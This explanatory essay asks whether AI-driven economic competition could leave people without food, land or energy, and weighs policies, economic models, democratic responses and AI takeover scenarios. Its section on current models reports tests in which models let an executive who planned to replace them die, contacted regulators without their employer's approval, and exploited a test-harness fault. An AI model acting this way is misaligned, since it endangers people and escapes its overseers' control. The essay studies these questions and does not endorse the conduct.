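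### Three policies from Korinek

Korinek suggests three ways to protect people from competition for scarce resources:

- A subsistence income would give every person a regular payment large enough to live on. The payment could shrink if technology made necessities cheaper.
- A human reservation would give people restricted property rights to some resources. The restriction might be that owners could use or lease the land but never sell it.
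- Steering progress means influencing which technologies people develop. A government could, for example, fund research on food that needs little land, or on machines that run on desert sunlight instead of farmland.

Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. State politicians decide the amount, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 payment came to $2.74 a day, less than the $3.02 a day that the World Bank estimates a healthy diet costs in North America. Alaskans with jobs could treat the dividend as extra income, but someone with no other income could not have lived on it.

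Steering companies away from machines that use farmland would not require paying anyone, but a government could steer only the companies within its reach. Firms in other countries might still build these machines if they were cheaper to run. New technology might also only delay the competition for land and energy if machines kept multiplying (see *How land, energy and water could move from human to machine use*).

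### Taxing the use of AI

A subsistence income needs funding other than taxes on wages. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and AI companies bill for. At a 10% rate, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold.

The customer's country would collect the tax, wherever the data centre was. Kenya, for example, could tax Kenyans' use of an American model, so the tax would help countries that have no AI companies of their own. Only companies with revenue above a threshold would pay.

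AI companies would have an incentive to report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues suggest having the cloud companies that run the models check the reports against their own records. If that failed, tax officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, a method borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do either of the first two reliably, and a company that ran an open model on its own chips could avoid all three.

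A tax on computing operations would probably be easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens because a company can rework its model to write the same text with fewer operations. Halving the operations needed for 1,000 tokens would halve the company's bill under a computing tax but would not change its token tax. They also expect opposition from the United States, which has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies' digital services, and suggest that groups of countries act together.

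The tax would apply only to final customers, because taxing sales between businesses would discourage investment. For a 10% rate to raise 0.6% of output, final customers would have to spend 6% of output on tokens. That might be realistic while people are still the main buyers, which is the period Irwin and colleagues have in mind. A machine-only economy would have no human customers to tax. Irwin and colleagues mention that governments would by then need to take a share of AI capital itself, but they give no details because they consider that stage an extreme forecast.

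A tax on large fortunes would not depend on who buys AI services. The World Inequality Lab estimates that a modest global minimum tax on people worth more than about $100 million could raise between 0.45% and 1.11% of world GDP. If the world economy grew tenfold and food prices stayed the same, feeding everyone would cost about 0.6% of world GDP.

### Industries that serve only people

Critch wants to protect people through business as well as government. He argues that humanity should give lasting priority to industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. A hospital chain loses customers if people die or go broke, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep them alive and able to pay. Critch compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules in its own favour, but with humanity as the special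 interest. He has started a healthcare company. He wants such industries to gain enough from AI in the next few years to keep up with the machine economy.

A reader asked Critch how people could keep control of the rules once they had no economic, political or military power. He replied that they would have to keep some of that power, almost by definition, and that he had no plan for keeping control without it.

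Even if people keep some power, the industries that serve them probably could not replace a public income, though they could help to defend one. Hospitals and schools get their money from people, or from governments that tax people, so they would lose influence as people lost income. Farmers may also be unreliable allies. American maize growers backed the ethanol rules that helped to raise food prices before 2008, and a landowner who can lease a field for solar panels has less reason to care whether people can afford food.

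### Cash or reserved land

A fixed cash payment buys less food as food prices rise. The European Commission reports that the average cost of a healthy diet rose from $2.94 a day in 2017 to $4.28 in 2025. A daily payment of $2.94 would have covered the whole diet in 2017 but only 69% of it in 2025.

Governments often raise benefits in line with average prices, which could leave recipients less able to buy food in an AI-run economy. Suppose machines halved average prices while the price of bread doubled. A payment tied to average prices would fall by half and buy only a quarter as much bread.

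Tying payments to the price of food would fix this, and the United States already does something similar with its food benefits. But the government would have to spend more whenever food prices rose. If machines and people were bidding for a fixed supply of land, the larger payments would also push up land prices, and part of the money would go to landowners.

If land is reserved for growing food, people do not have to outbid other buyers to keep eating from it. A hectare of wheat yields the same amount of bread whether a data centre would pay $600 or $6 million for the site. At American yields, growing enough wheat for 8.2 billion people would take about 510 million hectares, or a third of the world's cropland, and a varied diet would take more.

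An energy reserve could do the same job if food made from electricity became practical. At 4,500 kilowatt-hours per person a year, feeding everyone would take about 37,000 TWh annually, a fifth more electricity than the world generated in 2024. In an economy that used a hundred times as much energy as today's, that would be about 0.2% of the total.

A reserve works only if its owners cannot sell it. Otherwise, a hungry family might accept a large offer, spend the money and have no field to go back to. The United States stopped dividing tribal land in 1934 and has since held much of what was left in trust, where owners generally cannot sell it without federal approval. The area of this land has been fairly stable since. The restriction also makes it harder to borrow, because banks rarely accept trust land as security for a loan, and many families on it remain poor.

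A reserve would also have to include water, fertiliser, seed and the means to work the land. A wheat field is of little use if a data centre upstream takes the water that irrigates it. Even with these inputs, a reserve would not keep the air cool enough for wheat, and it would last only as long as the people or AI systems enforcing the law kept protecting it.

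## Whether AI systems would choose to keep people alive

An AI system that doesn't need food might still run farms, because developers build AI systems to serve people and people want to eat. Similarly, a vet buys medicine for illnesses she can't catch, and a hospital cook prepares meals she will never eat. This objection accepts that machines and people have different needs, but denies that we can infer from this what the machines will produce.

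### Obedience, concern and indifference

The strength of the objection depends on what the AI systems are trying to do. They might obey their owners, care about people in general, or do neither.

An obedient AI system grows wheat if its owner asks for it. Such systems would let people starve only if their owners wanted other things more, so the argument depends on an extra assumption about what owners want. Because the owners would still feed themselves, obedient AI could leave most of humanity hungry but would be unlikely to kill everyone, unless the owners also ruined the climate or lost track of what their systems were doing.

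An AI system that cared about people in general would feed those who could not pay. It might also refuse an order to replace a region's last wheat fields with solar panels. If AI systems cared about people in this way, the argument that they might stop meeting human survival needs would require a different premise, perhaps that they misjudge what people need or that they lose their land and energy to less generous competitors.

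An AI system indifferent to people would still sell food to those with money, just as a baker can serve customers he dislikes. If they ran out of money, the system would have no motive to keep growing food for them. The argument from different needs applies fully only in this case.

A real economy might contain all three kinds, and the first two can conflict. An owner whose AI system refused a profitable order might replace it with one that obeyed.

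### Why obedience might not be enough

Critch supports research on making AI systems obedient because it could prevent an early loss of control. He doesn't expect this research to stop industrial dehumanization, because obedient systems serve whoever directs them, including people who would accept humanity's replacement (see *Whether people would notice and stop the decline*). He also expects AGI to make economic competition much fiercer, and fiercer competition rewards owners who spend nothing on other people.

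How far a company falls behind its competitors by keeping people alive depends on how much it spends on them. Two equally large companies that reinvest their profits might each grow by 30% a year. If one instead gives away 10% of its profits to feed people, it grows by 27% a year, and after 30 years it has a third of the two companies' combined capital. If it gives away 1%, it has 48%.

In an economy ten times as large as today's, feeding everyone would cost about 0.6% of output at present food prices. If all owners contributed, it would take a long time for the expense to hurt them competitively. If only a few did, each would have to give much more. The richest 0.001% of people hold about 6% of the world's wealth. If they also received 6% of its income and fed everyone on their own, they would spend a tenth of their income doing so. A tax would avoid putting them at a disadvantage because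 their competitors would have to pay it too.

### Machines that build machines

Competition could also change the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes ask whether a market would keep machines producing for people if the machines also built their own replacements.

In the model, machines use electricity to make output, which can become goods for people or new machines. The electricity supply is fixed. People own the electricity and all the firms, and each firm decides how much power its machine gets, so people can unplug any machine. But the machine's software determines what it makes. Each machine first builds at most h new machines, then turns any remaining output into goods for people. It also copies its software onto the machines it builds.

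Each machine lasts for one round of production, so a steady economy needs each one to build exactly one replacement. What is left for people is

C = F(H, 1) − H

Here C is consumption, H is the number of machines, and F(H, 1) is the output they make with the one unit of electricity available. The table uses an invented formula for output, 4H ÷ (H + 1).

| Machines | Output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
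|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one machine. With three, the economy produces 50% more and people get nothing.

Ely and Szentes then introduce a few machines with slightly different software, perhaps because of a copying error. If the variants multiply faster than the normal machines, they eventually take over. Ely and Szentes study whether market prices can prevent this.

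#### When buyers can read the software

With full transparency, buyers know exactly what each machine will do, and they might pay nothing for a machine whose software would make it build more than one replacement. A firm that owned such a machine would then lose money by giving it enough power to build the extra copies, so the firm would give it less. Such machines would not spread, and people would get as much as the economy could provide.

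Ely and Szentes prove that a stable market of this kind exists, but it depends on prices. If buyers paid the same for every machine, firms would have no reason to give the variants less power, and the variants would spread even though everyone could read their software.

#### When buyers can only measure performance

Ely and Szentes consider this case more realistic because nobody can fully predict what a modern AI model will do by reading its code. Buyers see only a measurement of how many machines each machine built, which can be off by up to *a* in either direction. A normal machine can produce any reading up to 1 + *a*, so a higher reading shows that the machine is a variant.

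Even if people destroyed every machine built by a variant that gave itself away, the number of variants would on average change in each round by a factor of

h × G(1 + a − h)

The second term is the probability that the variant's reading stays within the normal range. Suppose the error is at most 0.1, with larger errors steadily less likely. A variant that builds 1.05 machines then has a reading outside the normal range 12.5% of the time, which leaves 1.05 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92 copies, so it dies out. A variant that builds 1.01 machines has a reading outside the range only 0.5% of the time, which leaves about 1.005 copies, so it spreads.

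Halving a variant's extra output halves its advantage, but in this example it cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. A variant whose extra output is small enough can therefore always spread. Better measurements lower that threshold but never stop every variant. Ely and Szentes prove that, unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome is that machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

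Human ownership does not keep people alive in this model. People own every firm and all the electricity, which would meet Korinek's first condition for human survival. In the final state, however, machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so the owners have no income and there is no food for sale.

#### How far the result applies

The proof shows which outcome lasts, but not how quickly the economy reaches it. At a growth factor of 1.005, variants that started as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 rounds to become as numerous as the normal machines. That would take about 2,800 years if each round lasted a year, or under eight years if each lasted a day.

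The proof also assumes that the largest measurement errors are extremely rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the variant that builds 1.01 machines would be detected 5% of the time and would die out, provided people destroyed its copies. Buyers in the model also see only one reading per machine. With records of a machine's ancestors, they could average many readings and detect a much smaller deviation.

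People in the model cannot rewrite the machines' software, but a real factory could install a checked master copy on every new machine instead of letting old machines copy themselves. The model also has no government to cut off the machines' electricity when food runs out, although the machines could not stop one from doing so. Both safeguards would weaken if AI systems also checked the software, kept the records and advised the government.

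#### Breeding instead of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object more broadly to evolutionary arguments of this sort. They respond to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that natural selection would give AI systems instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. They compare AI development with animal domestication. Farmers decide which animals breed and can choose docile ones, whereas wild animals have to compete to survive. Boudry defended this position again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

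The comparison is persuasive as long as people choose which AI systems to copy and can see the traits that matter. Ely and Szentes's model has no wild machines and no conflict between machines and people. People in it are like farmers who keep breeding from animals that differ slightly from what they want because they can't see the differences. Boudry and Friederich were not responding to that model, and their objection holds against it only if people can detect or correct small changes.

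Ellen, whose theory of machine needs appeared earlier, doubts that machines that cared about people would keep doing so. Those that spent everything on growth would gradually outnumber the rest. But if caring for people cost only 1% of profits, this shift would take centuries in the example of the two companies. Systems that cared about people could also protect one another by refusing to trade with those that didn't, or by supporting a tax on all systems.

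### Whether sparing people would be cheap

An indifferent AI system might still leave people alone if harming them gained it nothing. Some people expect this because the Solar System is so large that machines would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky answers with a calculation. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

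πr² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here r is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up less than a billionth of their energy by letting this light reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but a stranger who asked would probably get nothing.

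Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page on the book's website, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, makes the same point with a pile of 41 stones. Keeping such a pile in your house would cost almost nothing, but you probably don't have one.

People could not count on trading their work for the sunlight either, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that their work would be worth the cost of keeping them alive. The same website's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that an AI system would rarely need people for its other goals. A system whose goal was to learn truths, for example, could do so more efficiently than by looking after billions of people.

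#### Slight concern

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident. He estimates that an AI system could gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and argues that a system that cares about people even slightly will therefore spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving wildlife and respecting gods they don't believe in.

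Readers of Yudkowsky's comparison found about $100 million in gifts from Arnault, or roughly 0.1% of his wealth at the time. Some of it went to Notre-Dame cathedral and some to French charities that feed people. The same share of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an equally generous AI system that controlled the Sun's output could spare Earth's sunlight if it chose to.

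Soares doubts that even AI systems that cared about people would choose to keep them alive. He would rather spend $5 helping fish become wiser and learn about friendship than spend it giving every fish exactly what it wanted. An AI system might similarly care about people but prefer to change them into something else. Christiano replies that human kindness includes respect for what weaker creatures actually want, and that people are the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

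*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, suggests that people may pick up small concerns from their surroundings because of peer pressure and their tribal ancestry, neither of which AI systems have. But AI systems learn from text written by people, and developers train them to be considerate, so concern could have sources other than human evolution. Neither side can reliably estimate how likely AI systems are to care slightly about people.

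#### The price on Earth

Yudkowsky's figure applies to machines that already collect energy all around the Sun. AI systems would start on Earth, where people need a much larger share of what is available. The table gives some of the requirements from earlier sections as a share of the total and as the same share of Arnault's $170 billion.

| What the machines would give up | Share | Out of $170 billion |
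|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight, out of the Sun's whole output | 0.000000045% | $77 |
| Collectors all along the Earth's orbit, allowing for the Sun's width | 0.7% | $1.2 billion |
| Electricity for everyone's food and cooling, in an economy using 100 times today's energy | 0.4% | $700 million |
| Land to grow enough wheat for everyone, out of all land | 3.4% | $5.8 billion |
| Energy growth from 100 to 1,080 times today's use, to avoid 12 °C of warming | 91% | $154 billion |

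The second row shows that even in space the price could be millions of times higher than $77, depending on how the builders arranged the collectors. The third row gives the cost if people live in cooled buildings and eat food made from electricity. The last row gives the cost of keeping the climate tolerable outdoors without cooling the planet artificially. An AI system with only a slight concern for people might pay for the cooled buildings but not for a tolerable climate outdoors.

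If industry could move into space, keeping the Earth livable might only delay the machines' growth. Christiano guesses that the delay would be about a month. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly estimates that the delay would most likely be less than a month and is very unlikely to exceed a year. Redwood thinks a delay of that length would lose the machines less than a billionth of everything they might eventually use.

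That is a small loss for an AI system with no rivals and billions of years ahead of it. A company competing with others would lose more. If its rivals grew by 30% a year, a one-year pause would leave it about 23% smaller than them. If they doubled every month, a one-month pause would leave it half their size. Christiano thinks conflict among AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because moving a few days faster could win one side a much larger share of resources.

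Redwood Research also lists impatience and neglect as reasons slight concern might fail to save people. It guesses that a system that had taken over would have some small reason to keep people alive in about 85% of cases, but that such a reason would be too weak about 20% of the time. Overall, it expects about half of humanity to die if misaligned AI systems take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Both estimates include deaths from fighting as well as from industrial growth. A reader who used the same reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, most of it from the possibility that AI systems might want to trade with aliens who cared about humans.

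All these numbers are guesses about a takeover in which AI systems seize nearly all power. In the slower process that Critch describes, people might keep some influence for decades, which should make it easier to protect them. But competition would also last longer if no single system could stop the others from expanding.

### How today's models behave

Experiments on current models give evidence of both concern and disregard for human life. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one test, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a deadly temperature. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel the automatic call for help. Anthropic stressed that the test was highly artificial.

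In another 2025 test by Anthropic, a model working for a fictional drug company found that the company had falsified safety data from a clinical trial. The model had been told to act boldly in line with its values, and it wrote to regulators without asking the company. It appeared to put patients ahead of its employer, which an obedient system would not have done.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on how hard models work at the tasks people give them. In a 2024 test, OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a computer and find a secret, but a fault had kept the computer from starting. The model found another fault in the test system and used it to start the computer with an instruction to hand over the secret. Yudkowsky argues that training models to solve difficult problems makes them persistent by default, and that companies will keep building persistent models because persistent ones earn more.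 The o1 test shows how a model might pursue a goal beyond what its developers expected, but nobody was harmed, so it is little evidence of whether the model would have stopped to protect someone.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that people should not take hope from the fact that models such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. He compared training to human evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. Once people had the technology, they invented sweeteners without calories. A model trained to be helpful might similarly learn a goal that produces helpful answers today and something else once it has more power. Christiano uses evolution to support the opposite conclusion, because many people are kind to weaker creatures even though evolution did not optimize for this.

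Such experiments are weak evidence of how later AI systems would run an economy. Developers may train those systems differently, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Most tests also involve one model and an obvious victim. A system managing farmland might approve thousands of leases to solar companies, each reducing the food available to people the system never encounters. A more realistic test would have many competing models run a simulated country where farms lose money, and record whether any kept growing food without being told to.

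## Whether people would notice and stop the decline

If farms closed and food ran short, people and their governments would notice. An elected government could ban solar panels on wheat fields, tax machine owners to pay for food, or cut off the machines' electricity. Critics of the argument expect governments to act long before most people are in danger. If they are right, people could lose their wages and still be safe.

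### Famine and democracy

Amartya Sen observed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, by which he meant a country with regular elections, opposition parties and a free press. India's last great famine was in 1943, four years before it became independent from Britain. In China, where voters could not remove Mao Zedong and officials reported false record harvests, about 30 million people died in the famine of 1959–61.

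Sen's explanation is that ministers never starve, so a famine does them little harm unless voters can punish them for it. Newspapers show the government where people are going hungry and show voters whether the government is helping.

Stopping a famine is also fairly cheap, because famines rarely affect more than 5–10% of a country's people. When drought ruined harvests in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, the state hired people to build roads and dig wells. At the peak it employed nearly 5 million, who spent their wages on food from elsewhere.

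Critics point to several exceptions. India had an elected government in 1966–67, when officials counted 2,353 deaths from starvation in the state of Bihar. In Malawi in 2002, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people died after a government agency sold most of the grain reserve. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south during a civil war.

Sen's supporters can answer that Sudan was not a functioning democracy, but Sen's claim becomes true by definition if any democracy with a famine counts as not functioning. Sudan also suggests that elections protect people only if the government fears losing their votes, and politicians in the capital had little to fear from southerners in a war zone.

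Democracies have done much less about ordinary undernourishment than about famine. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths every eight years or so as China's famine caused in total. A slow decline in an AI-run economy might look more like ordinary undernourishment than like a famine. If the price of food relative to incomes rose 5% a year, it would double in about 14 years, but no single year would look like an emergency.

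Voters also do less for hungry people abroad than at home. In 2008, Texas asked the US government to halve that year's ethanol target because its cattle farmers were paying more for feed. The government refused, even after food riots in Haiti and Egypt.

### The reaction to data centres

Many American communities voted to restrict data centres in 2026, while AI's use of resources was still small. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) lists five Ohio towns that banned data centres outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons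 of water a day, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) notes that only another public vote can reverse it.

The largest intervention was in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott on 3 August ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's power grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving the start-up of data centres that use 75 megawatts or more. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large projects could face delays but that the order left out many others. In September Abbott added an audit of water use and told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, as National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes.

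The permit halt lasted less than two months. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, and SpaceX soon received one for a planned $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause seems to have lasted longer. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT has until 10 December to report its findings.

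Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt data centre projects until lawmakers passed stricter rules. CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026) reports that she campaigned mainly on living costs and schools, so it would be a mistake to treat her victory as a vote on data centres. She takes office in January 2027 and will probably face a Republican-led legislature, according to KJZZ's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa wins race for Texas governor, ousting Greg Abbott* (2026).

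By August, companies had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects to the grid in Texas, mostly data centres, that would together use up to 474 gigawatts. Texas's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. Regulators expect that many of these projects will never be built, but the 204 that ERCOT provisionally placed in its top tier would alone use 66 gigawatts.

These events are good evidence that people would notice early. Data centres used only about 1.6% of the world's electricity in 2025, but voters were already objecting to their effect on power bills, water and noise. Money did not decide the local votes, even though a campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

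The votes are weaker evidence that people would stop the process. Some measures last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A company that cannot build in one Ohio town can try another state or another country. The limits may even enrich the owners of existing data centres by reducing competition. The voters of 2026 also had jobs and paid taxes, so their governments still had practical reasons to listen to them.

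### Why states have looked after people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' practical reasons for looking after their citizens matter more than most people realise. States have needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, so they have had to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. For example, Britain began to fund school meals in 1906, after the army had rejected many volunteers for the Boer War as unfit.

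Governments also depend on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders that obedient machines would carry out. In Petrograd in 1917, protests over bread shortages spread through the city, and troops sent to stop them joined the crowds. The tsar abdicated about a week after the protests began.

AGI could remove a government's need for its citizens' taxes and labor. The government could tax AI companies' profits instead of wages, use machines for public services, and police its cities with drones. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it started. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws that voters could not understand.

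A public income might make the decline harder to stop. People who live on government payments can't threaten to stop working or paying taxes, as workers can, and the government can threaten to cut their payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would escape their dependence on the economy by depending more on the state. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and countries that restricted AI might fall behind those that did not.

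However, elected governments look after people whose work they do not need. Retired people rarely serve in the army and often receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Votes can therefore protect people who have no economic power, as long as the losers of an election give up control of the police and army. Machines that obeyed only the sitting government would put that handover at risk.

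### Countries that live on oil

Oil-rich states, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because their governments can earn a great deal without taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their people. Irwin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI revenue and conclude that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

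But Irwin and colleagues overstate how badly such states treat their people. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries that give citizens free healthcare and schooling. The table compares three oil producers that have treated their people very differently.

| | Could voters remove the government when the oil money arrived? | Did the government still need its citizens? | What citizens received |
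|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Yes, for work and most of its revenue | Pensions, healthcare and a savings fund of about $2 trillion |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Less for taxes, but still for the army and police | Free healthcare, public jobs and cheap fuel |
| Equatorial Guinea | No | Very little | Poverty for most, great wealth for the ruling family |

Norwegians had equal voting rights by 1913, more than 50 years before companies found large amounts of oil there. Their government saves most of the oil money in a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of that fund each year. Saudi Arabia's rulers share their country's oil money partly to prevent unrest. In 2011, as uprisings spread through neighbouring countries, the king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

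In Equatorial Guinea, foreign companies pump the oil offshore with few local workers, and the president, who took power in a coup in 1979, has relied on bodyguards from Morocco. At the height of the oil boom, output per person matched that of some European countries, but a 2006 survey found that about three-quarters of people lived below the national poverty line. Of the three countries, Equatorial Guinea comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the government could manage without its people as workers or guards.

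Norway's experience suggests that a democracy can survive large oil revenues if its institutions are strong before the money arrives. But oil money pays for only about a quarter of the Norwegian budget, and the rest comes mostly from people who work and pay tax. An AI-run economy would be a harder test because workers' taxes would fund much less of the budget.

Researchers also disagree about how much harm oil does. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over a longer period and reported in 2011 that more oil had generally not made them more authoritarian. Some oil states may be badly governed because they already were before anyone found the oil.

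### People who would accept replacement

Governments might also fail to act because some powerful people don't want them to. Critch expects 1–10% of people to be willing to accept machines as humanity's successors, an attitude he calls successionism. Its supporters could work on the same projects without agreeing on their reasons or stating them openly.

The evidence for this is thin. Critch bases the claim on his own conversations with colleagues in AI, who may not be representative even of AI developers, and whose views tell us little about humanity in general. Some people also defend ideas in conversation that they would never act on.

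A minority this small would need a lot of help. Suppose successionists owned 5% of the world's capital in 2030. To own half by 2050, when Critch expects the last people to be dead or dying, they would have to increase their capital by about 39% a year while everyone else's grew by 20%. They would be more likely to succeed if many other owners cooperated for ordinary profit, but those owners want to live and could change their minds once they saw where the process was leading.

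One reader of Critch's post similarly argued that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the harder task is getting them to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it. They suggested that AI systems could help with both, and that a slow decline would leave time to use them.

### Whether the slow decline would be completed

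As mentioned earlier, another reader objected that AI systems able to run a whole economy would probably cause a faster extinction before the slow decline was complete. If so, the slow decline is less likely, but people are no safer, since a sudden takeover would give them even less time to respond. The slow decline could happen only if machines capable of taking over did not do so for years, either because they obeyed people or because rival systems kept one another in check. If they obeyed people, somebody could still order them to grow food, so the decline would continue only as long as those in charge allowed it.

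In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline, as when companies use their wealth to weaken regulation, but leave out feedback that would slow it, as when people who lose their jobs organise against AI.

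Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome:

- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that ruins it.
- Workers who depend on AI companies might defend them, while people who had lost their jobs formed a movement against them.
- Early choices can be hard to reverse, as when Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846.
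- The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI would not spread through all of them in the same way.
- Some people would grow attached to AI companions, while others would resent machines that told them what to do.

Jedlička concludes that the future is more likely to branch than to follow one smooth path. Fear or hope about superhuman AI might transform politics before such AI exists, a change he calls a social singularity. That change might or might not stop superhuman AI from being developed. He accepts that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before a sudden revolt, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that AI systems might still attempt a takeover.

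The data centre votes, held about three months after Jedlička's paper appeared, fit his account well. His historical examples are less encouraging. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–12, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. In the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, threshing machines were slow to return in some counties. Resistance makes a smooth decline unlikely, but people could resist and still lose, especially against a government that no longer needed them.

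### Signs that the process was under way

People would have a better chance of stopping the decline if they knew what to look for before food ran short. The table lists some signs that governments could track with existing statistics.

| Sign | Recent figure | What would be worrying | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output that people buy | About 70% of US GDP | A long fall while firms sell more and more to one another | An investment boom |
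| Cost of a healthy diet compared with income | $4.28 a day in 2025, more than about 2.7 billion people could afford | A rise lasting many years, including in rich countries | Drought, war or expensive fuel |
| Investment in farming and water systems | About $5 billion a year for public farm research in the United States | Falling investment while people still need as much food and water | Budget cuts |
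| Share of tax revenue that comes from people | More than four-fifths of US federal revenue | A rapid shift towards taxes on AI companies | A change in tax rates |

None of these signs would prove much by itself. Chinese households buy only about 40% of their country's output, yet they are not starving. American spending on public farm research fell by about a third between 2002 and 2019, long before AI could have been the reason. The signs would be more worrying if all four appeared together and persisted through good and bad harvests.

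Food prices compared with wages might be the last indicator to show a problem. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for decades and then collapse within a few years, so food could seem more affordable than ever until shortly before the crisis. Investment should fall earlier. For example, breeding a new wheat variety takes about ten years, so if seed companies stopped this work, farmers would not notice the lack of new varieties until much later.

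How long people have to act also depends on the type of damage. A government that waited until people went hungry could still clear solar panels from a field and have wheat growing there again within a year or two. But it could not quickly remove the carbon dioxide that factories had already released, so it might be too late to protect the climate.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring people's influence as well as their living standards. They would track how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, how complex laws have become, and whether democratic methods still change what governments do. The data centre measures of November 2026 provide a simple check on whether democratic methods still work. If companies found ways to build in those towns anyway, it would be a warning that people were losing influence, even if food were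 still cheap.
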